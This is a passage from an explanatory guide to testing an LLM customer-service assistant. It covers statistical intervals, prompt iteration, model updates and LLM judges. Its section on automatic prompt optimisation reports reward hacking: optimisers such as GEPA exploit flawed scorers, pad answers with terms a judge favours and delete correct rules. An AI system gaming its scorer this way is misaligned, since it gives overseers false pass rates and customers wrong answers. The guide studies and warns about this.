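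NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026) distinguishes "benchmark accuracy", which is performance on the particular questions in the test, from "generalized accuracy", which is performance on the wider population of similar questions. A single score can blur the two. The shop cares mainly about generalized accuracy, since customers will ask questions outside its 400 cases. The interval above applies to that wider population, and only if the cases represent it.

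The usual formula works poorly for small test sets. Bowyer and colleagues simulated tests with known pass rates and found that, with 100 cases, the formula's 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. They recommend the Wilson interval, which standard statistical software can calculate, or a Bayesian one. For 46 passes out of 50, the usual formula gives an interval of 84.5% to 99.5%, while the Wilson interval is 81.2% to 96.8%. If all 50 cases pass, the usual formula gives an interval of zero width, as though the product could never fail, while the Wilson interval is 92.9% to 100%.

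In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) also studied sets of fewer than 100 cases and built a tool that automatically chooses suitable statistical methods. The tool reports no statistics for fewer than 15 cases. Arawjo warns against the bootstrap, a popular way to estimate uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the results, because it is often badly calibrated on small sets. Bowyer's simulations also suggested this problem.

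### Comparing two builds

When the team changes the prompt, it wants to know whether the new build is better than the old one. It should run both on the same cases and compare them case by case. In this invented example, the old build passes 368 of 400 cases (92%) and the new one passes 380 (95%):

| | New build passes | New build fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Old build passes** | 364 | 4 |
| **Old build fails** | 16 | 16 |

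The two builds agreed on 380 of the cases, so those cases don't show which build is better. A paired comparison gives each case a difference of +1, 0 or −1 and calculates the standard error from those differences. The 95% interval for the improvement then runs from 0.8 to 5.2 points, which is reasonable evidence of an improvement. If the team instead treated the two scores as coming from separate sets of questions, the interval would run from −0.4 to 6.4 points, so the new build might be no better. The four cases that only the old build passed are possible regressions, and someone should read them even though the overall score rose.

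Paired analysis can greatly reduce the amount of testing needed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Wang (2025) showing that it can be several times more powerful at detecting a real difference.

### Repeated runs are not new cases

Running each question several times reveals which ones the assistant answers correctly on some attempts and wrongly on others. It does not make up for having too few questions, because running 80 questions five times produces 400 answers about the same 80 questions and no information about the ones the team left out.

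*Evaluating Local Language Model Agents for Data Engineering* (2026) describes a test with 15 tasks, each repeated five times. The paper bases its intervals on the 15 tasks and notes that treating all the attempts as independent would typically have made them about 1.5 times narrower. The difference can be larger, since standard errors that allow for repeated sampling can be more than three times the usual ones, according to *evalci* (2026).

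Reworded questions cause a similar problem. Qiu compared sets of 100 maths problems. When each problem came from a different template, the score typically varied by 2.7 points (the standard deviation) from one draw to another. When the problems came from ten templates with ten variants each, it varied by 9.2 points. A model that could solve one variant could usually solve the others, so the extra variants added little information.

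Statisticians measure the loss with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of cases from each source, and ρ (rho) measures how similar the results from one source are, with 1 meaning identical. Dividing the number of cases by the design effect gives roughly the equivalent number of independent cases. Suppose the shop writes 80 questions in five wordings each. If ρ were 0.74, as Qiu estimated for the maths templates, the design effect would be about 4. The 400 cases would be equivalent to about 100 independent ones, and the interval would widen from plus or minus 2.7 points to 5.3.

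The loss is sometimes smaller. For coding tasks from the same software project, ρ was only about 0.04, which would make the 400 cases equivalent to about 350 independent ones. The shop would have to estimate ρ from its own earlier results. Until then, it is safest to count only the 80 distinct questions.

### What it means to find no failures

The shop's specification forbids repeating a card number in any answer. Even if the assistant passes every test of this requirement, its failure rate could still be above zero. The rule of three gives an upper limit on that rate.

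If the true failure rate is p, the chance that one case passes is 1 − p, and the chance that n independent cases all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so np ≈ 3 and p ≈ 3/n.

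With no failures in 300 cases, the failure rate could still be as high as 1%. If customers asked the assistant 50,000 such questions a year (an invented figure), that rate would mean up to 500 leaks. The rule also holds only if the cases resemble real use and the scorer notices every failure. A few hundred polite questions can't show how the assistant responds to someone trying to extract a card number, which is one reason for red teaming.

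### Do 10,000 prompts detect a 0.01% failure rate?

The same reasoning can be used to check a published figure. In a footnote to its Starter Kit, IMDA states that detecting a 0.01% failure rate with 99.99% confidence would take roughly 10,000 prompts per risk category, citing the AI Verify Foundation's pilot report. The claim appears there in a guest article by Safeer Mohiuddin, a co-founder of the testing firm Guardrails AI, who gives no calculation for it.

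If each prompt independently has a probability p of causing a failure, the chance of seeing at least one failure in n prompts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 0.0001 and n = 10,000, this is about 63%, so a tester would have about a 37% chance of seeing no failures. A 95% chance of seeing at least one would take about 30,000 prompts, and a 99.99% chance would take about 92,000.

The published figure is therefore too low by a factor of about nine, assuming that "detecting" a failure rate means seeing one failure. Neither document gives another definition. Mohiuddin may have used 1 ÷ 0.0001 = 10,000, which is the number of prompts that would produce one failure on average. The correct figure strengthens his argument that testers cannot find very rare failures by brute force and need more targeted methods.

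### How many cases does the shop need?

IMDA says there is no "magic number", but suggests at least 30–50 prompts for a narrow topic and 100–200 for a wider one. It also suggests putting more effort into unusual cases where the risk is higher, and keeping the set small enough for people to review. The table below shows what testers can conclude from sets of these sizes, assuming the cases are independent. The second column uses Wilson intervals.

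| Cases | 95% interval if 90% pass | Highest plausible failure rate if none fail | Chance of seeing a fault that affects 1% of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 74–97% | 9.5% | 26% |
| 50 | 79–96% | 5.8% | 39% |
| 100 | 83–94% | 3.0% | 63% |
| 200 | 85–93% | 1.5% | 87% |

These sizes are reasonable for finding common faults, since even 30 cases give a 96% chance of revealing a fault that affects one question in ten. But the sizes are too small for the shop's stricter thresholds. If the assistant gives the right return period in 194 of 200 cases, it scores exactly 97%, but the interval runs from 93.6% to 98.6%, so its true rate could easily be below the threshold.

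NAAIMES recommends a power analysis, a calculation, done in advance, of how many cases a test needs for a good chance of detecting what matters. Suppose the shop wants the whole interval to lie above 97%. With 300 cases, the assistant could fail no more than three. An assistant with a true pass rate of 99% would stay within that limit only about 65% of the time, so the shop would often hold back a build that was good enough. With 600 cases, it could fail up to nine, and the same assistant would stay within the limit about 92% of the time.

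## How are prompts designed and changed without breaking something else?

Once the shop has test cases, its developers can write a system prompt and test it. The model isn't given the specification, so the developers have to put each requirement into the prompt in a form the model can follow. Some requirements become instructions, such as the shop's rules to answer only from the policy documents and to hand other questions to staff. Others become examples or format rules. An example might show a customer asking about headphones and a reply that asks when she bought them. A format rule might require each answer to end with the name of the policy page, so that the shop's code can turn it into a link.

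Real system prompts consist mostly of working instructions like these. *Configuration, Not Conscience* (2026) analysed prompts, some of them leaked, from four community collections and found that tool-use rules, formatting requirements and descriptions of capabilities took up more space than safety rules and refusals.

Every later test result depends on which version of the prompt the testers used. If the shop's red teamers test Tuesday's prompt and its bias testers test Thursday's, they are testing different products. GitHub's engineers therefore treat prompts like code. They record each change, keep old versions so they can return to them, and log the prompt, model, dataset version and system configuration for every run.

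### Which requirements belong in the prompt?

Putting the whole specification into the prompt can make a model follow its requirements less reliably. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, tested this with 60 requirements for three tasks: explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions. Models followed a requirement 98.7% of the time on average when it was the only one in the prompt. With 19 requirements at once, the average fell to 85.0% for GPT-4o and 79.7% for the smaller Llama 3.3. Some requirements conflicted, but the models also neglected others that had no obvious conflict.

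Leaving requirements out of a prompt can also cause problems. The models still met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time in 41.1% of cases, but this fell to 22.9% for requirements that apply only in certain circumstances, such as warning travellers about the weather. When the model changed version, how often it met a requirement was almost twice as likely to drop by more than 20% if the prompt didn't state that requirement.

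These models are now old, and newer ones can probably follow longer lists. But a team still needs to test requirements it left out of the prompt. The refund assistant may ask for a purchase date without being instructed to, then stop asking after the next model update.

### One cycle of changes

Developers improve a prompt by repeating a short cycle. The figures in this example are invented:

1. **Run a baseline.** The current build passes 270 of the 300 cases that the shop has set aside for tuning.
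2. **Read and group the failures.** In 14 cases, the assistant failed to ask for a purchase date. In ten, the search step fetched the wrong page, and in six, the reference answer was out of date. Only the 14 missing questions call for a new prompt.
3. **Change one thing.** The developers add "If the answer depends on when the customer bought the item, ask for the date."
4. **Rerun the whole test set.** Twelve of the 14 cases now pass, but five others fail because the assistant also asks for a date when a customer wants to know whether the shop sells gift cards.
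5. **Keep or revert.** The total has risen to 277, so the developers could keep the change, but they would do better to narrow the instruction and run the tests again.

If the developers had rerun only the 14 failures, they would have missed the five new ones. If they had also repaired the search step in the same run, they would not have known which change caused the new failures. A better total does not always justify keeping a change. If one of the new failures had revealed a card number, the developers should have reverted the change however many other cases it fixed.

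This cycle can still miss a regression if the test set does not cover what the change affects. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes an example. Developers of Claude Code, the company's programming assistant, wanted shorter replies from a new model, Claude Opus 4.7, so they added an instruction limiting text between tool calls to 25 words and final responses to 100 words unless the task required more detail. Several weeks of internal tests showed no regressions, so Anthropic released the change on 16 April 2026.

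While investigating complaints about the product, engineers removed lines from the prompt and ran a broader set of tests to measure each line's effect. One test showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.7 and its predecessor, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April. A drop that small is easy to miss because it would be about three cases in a set of 100. The company now runs a broad suite of tests on each model whenever it changes this prompt.

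### Why test prompt and model changes separately?

Teams often have to change the prompt and the model at about the same time, for example when a supplier retires a model. GitHub's engineers test each change separately before testing them together. For the shop, this would mean four runs (the pass rates are invented):

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| **Old prompt** | 92% | 94% |
| **New prompt** | 95% | 91% |

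Here each change helps by itself, but together they do harm. A team that tested only the combination might reject two useful changes. A team that tested the changes only separately might expect about 97% and release a build worse than the old one.

Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (*The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, 2026) found that the effect of a new model can depend heavily on the prompt. They tested two prompting methods for grading how relevant a passage is to a search query, changing the model but keeping the prompts fixed. On one dataset, moving from GPT-4o mini to GPT-5 mini cut one method's exact agreement with human graders from 55.80% to 35.63%, but raised the other's from 38.95% to 45.06%.

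A model update can also break individual cases while the average score improves. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) looked for a warning sign, such as the new model's low confidence in an answer, that would predict these cases. No sign worked across all the tasks and updates, so teams still need to rerun their tests.

GitHub's engineers add that a stronger model may do better with a simpler prompt. After an upgrade, it is worth testing whether old instructions are still needed.

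### Commey's experiment with five prompts

Commey tested whether prompt additions that sound like general improvements help every task. The experiment used two small open models from 2024, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, and three suites of 30 cases. The extraction suite asked for information such as invoice details in JSON, a structured format that other programs can read. The retrieval suite supplied source passages and checked the answers for citation markers and expected terms. The instruction suite checked whether the model met requirements such as the number of bullet points and refused when it should. A case passed only if the output met every check.

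Commey compared five prompt conditions:

- **A:** the task prompt with a minimal system prompt
- **B:** A plus a short reminder to follow instructions
- **C:** A plus generic rules at the end of the user prompt
- **D:** A plus a full "improved" system prompt
- **E:** A plus general guidance that explicitly preserved each task's rules on format and sources

The table gives the number of cases passed out of 30:

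| Model and suite | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, extraction | 0 | 0 | 2 | 28 | 29 |
| Llama 3, retrieval | 19 | 19 | 22 | 16 | 16 |
| Llama 3, instructions | 20 | 20 | 20 | 24 | 24 |
| Qwen 2.5, extraction | 4 | 4 | 22 | 30 | 25 |
| Qwen 2.5, retrieval | 26 | 24 | 9 | 16 | 21 |
| Qwen 2.5, instructions | 20 | 20 | 17 | 19 | 23 |

No condition was best on every test. The generic rules in C cut Qwen's retrieval passes from 26 to 9, but raised its extraction passes from 4 to 22 and slightly improved Llama's retrieval result. Even condition E, which Commey wrote to avoid conflicts with the task, lowered both models' retrieval scores. The retrieval checks do not test whether the sources supported each claim, so Qwen may have failed them by leaving out citations, without inventing anything.

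The fall from 26 to 9 looks far too large to be chance, with 95% confidence intervals of about 70–95% and 17–48%. These intervals assume 30 independent cases, but Commey produced the retrieval suite by adding template-based cases to 15 handwritten ones. If each added case duplicated a handwritten one, there would be only 15 independent cases. The intervals would then widen to about 62–96% and 13–55%, but they still would not overlap.

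A less favourable possibility is that the added cases all shared one weakness. They could then account for 15 of the 17 lost passes, and the handwritten cases would have lost only two. The experiment is good evidence that generic rules can do serious damage, but it gives little indication of how much damage to expect on other questions.

The extraction result depends on the scoring as well as the prompt. In an earlier test of Llama 3 on 20 handwritten cases, the baseline prompt passed all 20 and the improved prompt passed 18. In the later test, the baseline passed none of 30, often because the model surrounded the JSON with explanations or formatting marks. The baseline probably did worse because the later test was stricter, normally requiring the entire response to be valid JSON. A product whose code can remove the extra text might not need the longer prompt.

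Commey also proposes a Minimum Viable Evaluation Suite, a list of what a team needs for others to be able to check its decisions:

- Every application needs a varied test set, explicit checks, recorded prompt and model versions, and a sample that people have reviewed. Commey suggests at least 100 cases for an early product, which is more than any of the suites in the experiment.
- Products that use retrieval also need labels showing which documents each answer should come from, separate scores for the search step, citation checks, and questions that the documents cannot answer.
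- Agents, which carry out tasks using software tools, also need multi-step tests, a success rate for each tool, a sandbox (an isolated test environment) and a review of irreversible actions.

The refund assistant would need the general items and those for retrieval.

### Are current models still sensitive to prompts?

Older models could be extremely sensitive to prompt wording. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) cites a gap of 45 percentage points between the best and worst prompts for Llama 2 70B. Some of the reported sensitivity came from how researchers scored the answers. In *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025), Hua, Tang and colleagues tested seven models with 12 prompt templates and found that rigid answer matching often rejected correct answers that were worded unexpectedly.

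Newer models are still sensitive to small changes in a prompt. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) altered benchmark questions without changing their meaning. Across six multiple-choice benchmarks, the most harmful kind of typo or other word-level change lowered scores by an average of 6.5 points for Claude Opus 4.5 and 9.3 for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning. Paraphrasing lowered scores by only 0.4 points for Opus but 5.7 for GPT-5. These changes are more like a customer's careless typing than a developer's edit to the system prompt.

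*When Scientific Contradictions Are Lost in Translation* (2026) found that more recent models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, also answered differently when a problem was presented in scientific rather than formal terms, with larger effects in the Claude models. But *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) reports that Opus 5 passed 34 to 37 of 45 programming tasks under every Claude Code configuration tested, including a year-old release. That experiment varied the surrounding software rather than the prompt alone, and 45 tasks are too few to rule out a moderate difference.

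A seemingly harmless rewording is probably less likely to make performance collapse in the strongest current models than in Llama 2. But developers usually edit a prompt to change the model's behaviour, and these edits can still have unwanted effects, as Anthropic's word limit did on a model released in 2026. Developers therefore still need to rerun the tests after editing a prompt, even with better models.

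### Automatic prompt optimisation

Developers can also have software write and test new versions of a prompt. Biddulph and Carroll (2026), in *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, describe how one such tool, GEPA, works:

1. One model answers a small batch of cases using the current prompt, and a scorer grades the answers.
2. Another model reads the prompt, the answers and the scores, and proposes a revision.
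3. GEPA tries the revision on the same batch. If the average score rises, it runs the new prompt on a separate validation set and adds it to a pool.
4. It chooses the next prompt to revise from those that scored best on at least one validation case, so that a single early success does not dominate the search.
5. When the budget runs out, it returns the prompt with the highest average validation score.

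The gains from automatic optimisation vary. Yang and colleagues found that two standard optimisers helped on some tasks and slightly worsened results on another. Optimisers that used a separate check for each requirement improved results by 4.8% on average. In *Evaluating LLM Security Review Agents with Operationally Sourced Ground Truth* (2026), optimisation raised GPT-5.5's score from 52% to 57% on 40 cases, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.65).

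The main risk is that the optimiser exploits the scorer's mistakes. Suppose the shop's scorer passes any answer about electronics that contains "14 days". The optimiser could raise the score by adding an instruction to mention 14 days in every answer, and customers asking about coats would get the wrong deadline.

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) reports similar failures from several months of running optimisers on contract review and other work. One optimiser filled the model's explanations with terms that the model judge favoured. The pass rate for explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system became no more precise at finding defects. In another case, a label wrongly marked an agreement as compliant when it lacked required tax clauses, and the optimiser responded by deleting correct tax rules from the prompt. Wahi's test sets were small, but the cases show how such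 failures happen.

Biddulph and Carroll gave GEPA, a prompt optimiser, deliberately flawed scorers. One rewarded a wrong answer whenever the question contained a hint pointing to it. Optimisation generally raised the flawed score while true quality fell. The resulting prompts often described the exploit openly, and removing those lines reduced the bad behaviour. In most runs, the researchers had told the optimiser to look for exploits, so the results do not show how often it would find them in ordinary use.

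A person should therefore read an optimised prompt before anyone adopts it. Wahi (2026) points out in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* that a small edit can have large effects that are hard to predict, so reading alone is not enough. Held-back cases can reveal overfitting, but they will show the same false improvement if the same faulty scorer grades them. The shop also needs someone to grade a sample of answers from the old and new prompts without seeing the automatic scores.

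## How are open-ended answers scored, and can the scorer be trusted?

A pass rate depends on a scorer telling good answers from bad ones. No scorer does this perfectly for free text, and scoring mistakes change the pass rate.

### What each kind of scorer can detect

Suppose the shop's reference answer to a question is "You can return headphones within 14 days." One build outputs "Electronics must come back within two weeks", which is correct. Another outputs "You can return headphones within 40 days", which is wrong.

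The cheapest scorer is a rule in code. A rule that looks for "14 days" rejects both the wrong answer and the correct one, and it would accept "The limit of 14 days does not apply to headphones." Rules work much better for things with an exact form, such as valid JSON, a response time or a card number. hamel.dev recommends trying them first and gives the example of an assistant that manages contacts. The tester asks it to create a contact, then queries the database to check that exactly one matching record exists. The rule checks what the assistant did, so the wording of the reply doesn't matter.

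Word-overlap measures are almost as easy to run. BLEU measures how much of the output's wording appears in the reference answer, and ROUGE mainly measures how much of the reference's wording appears in the output. Both would score the shop's wrong answer above its correct one, because the wrong answer shares six of the reference's seven words and the correct one shares only "within".

Measures of similarity in meaning, such as BERTScore, convert text into lists of numbers that are close together when the texts mean similar things. They can score "two weeks" as close to "14 days". But they are likely to give "within 40 days" a high score too, because the rest of the sentence is identical. hamel.dev advises most teams not to grade answers with either kind of measure, though similarity is useful for testing a search step.

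A model judge costs more, but it can read the question, the policy and the answer, and apply criteria written in ordinary language. It can therefore accept "two weeks" and reject "40 days". It can also miss errors, especially if it lacks the information needed to recognise them. Checking every claim in an answer against the source documents is a specialised form of this task and has its own methods.

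People are the most expensive scorers, and they are slow and often disagree, but they can notice problems that nobody thought to put in the criteria. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (Li, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) cites a benchmark of medical tasks on which agreement between clinicians' ratings was only 0.43, where 1 is perfect agreement. A panel of model judges reached 0.47 on the same measure. A model judge can't be expected to match human ratings closely on tasks where experts disagree.

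### Pass or fail, grades and comparisons

A scorer can pass or fail an answer, grade it on a scale such as 1 to 5, or compare two answers and pick the better one.

hamel.dev recommends pass/fail for most purposes. Reviewers differ over what separates a 3 from a 4, they tend to choose the middle of the scale to avoid a hard decision, and it takes more cases to detect a real change in an average grade. The usual objection is that pass/fail hides gradual improvement. A team can deal with this by splitting a broad quality into several small checks, for example by recording that an answer includes four of five required facts.

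Comparisons suit qualities that are hard to define, such as tone, because it is often easier to say which of two answers is more polite than to say how polite each one is. They are less useful for deciding whether to release a product, because the new build may win 70% of comparisons with the old one even when both give customers the wrong deadline. Comparing many candidates also takes many judgments, since ten versions of a prompt make 45 pairs.

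The refund assistant's thresholds are percentages of acceptable answers, so it needs pass/fail checks. A short rubric might look like this:

| Check | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|
| Return period | States the period that the policy gives for this item, in any wording | States a different period, or leaves it out when the customer asked for it |
| Missing details | Asks for the purchase date or type of item if the answer depends on it | Guesses, or asks for something the customer has already said |
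| Handover | Passes the question to staff if the documents do not cover it | Invents an answer, or hands over a question that the documents settle |
| Card numbers (checked by code) | Contains no card number | Repeats any card number |

An answer passes overall only if it passes every check that applies to it. The team should also report each check separately, because someone who sees only that the overall pass rate fell from 95% to 91% can't tell what to fix.

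A rubric also needs examples of borderline cases. Suppose a customer who bought headphones 20 days ago asks whether she can return them, and the assistant replies, "Sorry, electronics have to come back within two weeks." This reply should pass the first check even though it never says "14 days" or "no". If two staff members disagree about whether it passes, the rubric needs another sentence to clarify the rule.

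### How a model judge is built and checked

Someone who knows the shop's policy well has to supply the standard for the judge to meet. hamel.dev suggests having a trusted expert label 100 to 200 answers for each kind of failure. For the "missing details" check, the work would go roughly as follows:

1. **Label.** A senior member of the returns desk marks 200 answers pass or fail and notes the reasons.
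2. **Split.** The team sets aside about 30 answers as possible examples for the judge's prompt, 85 for tuning it and 85 for a final test.
3. **Write the prompt.** The prompt describes one failure, explains what counts as a pass, and asks for a verdict with a reason. The judge receives only the material it needs, here the conversation and the relevant policy passage.
4. **Tune.** The developers run the judge on the tuning answers and read every disagreement with the expert. The cause may be a vague instruction, missing context or a mistake by the expert.
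5. **Test.** They run the finished judge once on the 85 answers that nobody used for tuning, and record how many good answers it passed and how many bad ones it failed.

hamel.dev considers it the most common mistake to ask one judge to catch too many kinds of error, so the shop would build separate judges for missing details and for handovers.

The labeled answers must include enough failures. hamel.dev suggests 30 to 50 good answers and 30 to 50 bad ones in both the tuning and test sets. If only one answer in ten is bad, 200 random answers will contain about 20 failures, which is far too few. The shop can add failures from earlier builds if they resemble the current build's.

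The expert should also label without seeing the judge's verdict. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) used a judge to check whether recommended products existed in a catalogue, and its labelling form displayed the verdict. The paper acknowledges that this pulls people's labels towards the judge's, which makes the judge look more accurate than it is.

The final test should be repeated whenever the judge model changes, because the new model may respond differently to the same prompt. Li and colleagues recommend fixing the judge's version and repeating the full set of checks before adopting an update. They also suggest regularly running some cases with known answers and investigating if the results shift by more than 5%. These runs help catch the changes that suppliers sometimes make to hosted models without notice.

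### Why 85% agreement can mean very little

Teams often report how often the judge and the expert agree. This number can be high even when the judge is nearly useless, because two graders who pass almost everything will agree most of the time by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. In this invented example, the expert and the judge each pass 180 of 200 answers:

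| | Judge passes | Judge fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Expert passes** | 165 | 15 |
| **Expert fails** | 15 | 5 |

The judge and the expert agree on 170 answers, or 85%. If each had passed 90% of answers at random, both would pass 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of them and both would fail 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, so the expected agreement is 82%. Kappa is therefore (0.85 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), or about 0.17. It is this low because the judge caught only five of the 20 answers the expert failed.

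In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) compared agreement and kappa for 21 model judges in March and April 2026, using about 541,000 judgments. On MT-Bench, a set of comparisons between chatbot answers, a judge that agreed with people about 85% of the time had a kappa of only about 0.48.

Chance probably explains less of the gap between agreement and kappa on MT-Bench than the paper suggests. If the benchmark's three possible verdicts (first answer better, second answer better, or tie) were equally common, 85% agreement would give a kappa of about 0.78. The paper's agreement rate leaves out comparisons that people called ties, while its kappa appears to include them, so the two figures seem to describe different sets of cases. Reporting kappa is still good advice, but the size of the gap on MT-Bench isn't a good guide to how much chance inflates agreement elsewhere.

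The study also found that a judge's rank on one task is a poor guide to its rank on another. Llama 3.3 70B came fifth of the 21 judges on MT-Bench, which measures people's preferences, and twentieth on JudgeBench, which tests whether a judge can identify the objectively correct answer. The shop therefore can't choose a judge from a leaderboard and skip the labelling.

### How a judge's mistakes shift the pass rate

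Kappa combines two kinds of mistake that have opposite effects on a pass rate. Failing a good answer lowers the rate, and passing a bad one raises it. Two measures keep them apart:

- **Sensitivity** is the share of good answers that the judge passes.
- **Specificity** is the share of bad answers that the judge fails.

Some guides, including hamel.dev's, count a failure as the "positive" result, which swaps the two names. Comparing figures therefore requires knowing which convention each source uses.

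The answers that a judge passes are a mixture of good answers it passed correctly and bad ones it missed:

observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Rearranging this gives the Rogan–Gladen correction, which epidemiologists have used since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

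The shop's specification requires the assistant to ask for missing details in 90% of the questions that need them. Suppose the judge passes 368 of 400 answers to such questions, or 92%, and has a sensitivity of 0.99 and a specificity of 0.60 (all invented figures). The best estimate of the true rate is (0.92 + 0.60 − 1) ÷ (0.99 + 0.60 − 1) = 0.52 ÷ 0.59, or about 88%. This is below the 90% requirement, even though the judge's pass rate was above it.

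For example, a judge might score 1,000 answers, of which 881 are good and 119 are bad. It passes 872 of the good ones and 48 of the bad ones, for a total of 920. The judge would agree with the expert about 94% of the time, with a kappa of about 0.69. Many teams would be satisfied with that, even though the judge passes 40% of the bad answers.

The corrected rate depends heavily on specificity. With the same observed rate and sensitivity, it changes as follows:

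| Specificity | Estimated true pass rate |
|---|---|
| 0.40 | 82% |
| 0.60 | 88% |
| 0.80 | 91% |
| 0.95 | 93% |

### How certain is the corrected rate?

The correction adds uncertainty because the team only has estimates of the judge's sensitivity and specificity. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a confidence interval that accounts for both this uncertainty and the limited number of test cases. If the shop estimated the two rates from 100 good answers and 100 bad ones, the 95% interval for the true pass rate would run from about 82% to 95%. That range includes the 90% threshold, so the shop couldn't tell whether the build meets the requirement.

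Running the judge on more answers, even an unlimited number, would narrow the interval only to about plus or minus 4.5 points, because the remaining uncertainty comes from the 200 labels. Lee and colleagues suggest labelling a few good and a few bad answers first, then using the results to decide which kind to label more of to narrow the interval faster.

The shop might do better without the judge here, because a judge that misses 40% of failures is poorly suited to deciding whether a build has reached a 90% pass rate. If staff graded 200 randomly chosen answers and passed 176 of them, the interval would be about 83% to 92%, which is narrower than the judge-based interval for the same number of labels. Staff also wouldn't have to find 100 bad answers. Lee and colleagues similarly find that the judge-based estimate beats human grading alone only under some conditions, which depend on the judge's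 accuracy and the true pass rate.

Correcting results for a judge's measured error rates is more useful when the judge is more accurate. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), GPT-5.4 judged whether pairs of items from different reviewers were similar. On 164 pairs that people had labelled, its sensitivity was 0.871 and its specificity 0.968. The researchers used these rates to correct results from 65,704 pairs, assuming the judge was equally accurate across all of them.

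That assumption can fail. In the recommender study, the judge's error rate was 2.3% for films, 7.5% for Yelp listings and 21.8% for Amazon products. Correcting for the judge's errors with too few labels can also give impossible results. The study's specificity estimate for films rested on three examples, and three of the four corrected rates came out below zero.

Comparing two models is even riskier. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) examines what happens when a team measures a judge's accuracy on one model's answers and reuses the figures for another's. The correction divides by sensitivity + specificity − 1, known as Youden's J. On biology questions, one judge had a J of 0.18 for one model's answers and 0.53 for the other's. In one of the biology comparisons, reusing the figures led to the confident but wrong conclusion that the better model was worse.

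The same could happen when the shop's supplier replaces its model. The new model may write more persuasive wrong answers, reducing the judge's specificity from 0.60 to 0.40. An observed score of 92% would then correspond to a true score of about 82%, but the shop would still believe it was 88% unless someone labelled some of the new model's answers. An alternative method, PPI++, starts with people's grades for the build being tested and uses the judge's verdicts to make the estimate more precise. It was more stable in Fiedler's simulations, but it needs new labels for each model.

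### Position, length and self-preference

Researchers have studied judges' biases since the early days of the method. Zheng and colleagues (2023), who introduced MT-Bench, found that GPT-4 gave the same verdict in only about two-thirds of cases when they swapped the order of two answers. Claude and GPT-3.5 preferred an answer padded with repetition more than 90% of the time. Those models are now obsolete, and newer judges behave quite differently from one another.

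Norman and colleagues measured position bias by how far the win rate for answers in one position departed from 50%. It was 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.4 for Claude Opus 4.6, but 8.3 for GPT-5.4, 12.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B. Repeating the test does not reveal this bias. Qwen's verdicts were almost perfectly repeatable, with a reliability of 0.992, because its error was consistent. The usual remedy is to run each comparison in both orders and count a win only if the same answer wins both times. The shop's pass/fail judge avoids this bias because it sees one answer at a time.

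The evidence on whether judges favor longer answers is contradictory. Norman and colleagues found almost no link between length and verdict in any of the 21 judges, with correlations below 0.011. *Judging the Judges* (2026) used pairs that included an expanded answer and found a strong preference for the longer one in Llama 3.3 70B (+0.44) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (+0.40). GPT-4o was nearly neutral (−0.04), and Claude Sonnet 4 slightly preferred the shorter answer (−0.12). Gemini 2.5 Pro appears in both studies, so the difference probably comes from the test material and how each study measured the bias. A team concerned about length bias should test its own judge, for example by padding 50 bad answers and checking whether any now pass.

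Self-preference is harder to measure, because a model that picks its own answer may have written the better one. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) accounted for this by comparing answers of roughly equal quality. It measured how often each of 20 models chose its own answer both times when the pair was shown in both orders, then subtracted how often the model chose a given answer when other models had written both. LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer 74% of the time, against a baseline of 43%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own 19% of the time, against a baseline of 42%. Eight models favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers, and three showed no clear bias.

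These results rely on two other models' scores to identify equally good answers. Those models' classifications matched people's on about 80% of deliberately difficult pairs, so some of the "equal" pairs were not equal. Yang and colleagues also asked biased judges to compare answers separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, and to decide by majority, which reduced the bias by 31.5% on average.

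A more capable model is not necessarily a fairer judge. Several leading models in the study could reliably pick out a clearly better answer, but strongly favoured their own when two answers were about equally good. The tasks were general requests for text, information or explanations, so the bias may be larger or smaller on narrow checks, such as whether an assistant asked for a purchase date.

Advice differs on whether the judge can be the same model as the product. Li and colleagues recommend a judge from a different model family, because models with similar training may share the same gaps in knowledge. According to hamel.dev, the same model is usually acceptable for a narrow pass/fail check, as long as its verdicts agree well with people's labels. Checking against those labels matters more than using a different model, because two models from different companies may still make the same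 mistake, and the labels can expose it. For the refund assistant, giving the judge the correct policy passage also makes mistakes less likely.

### The tests in MedJUDGE

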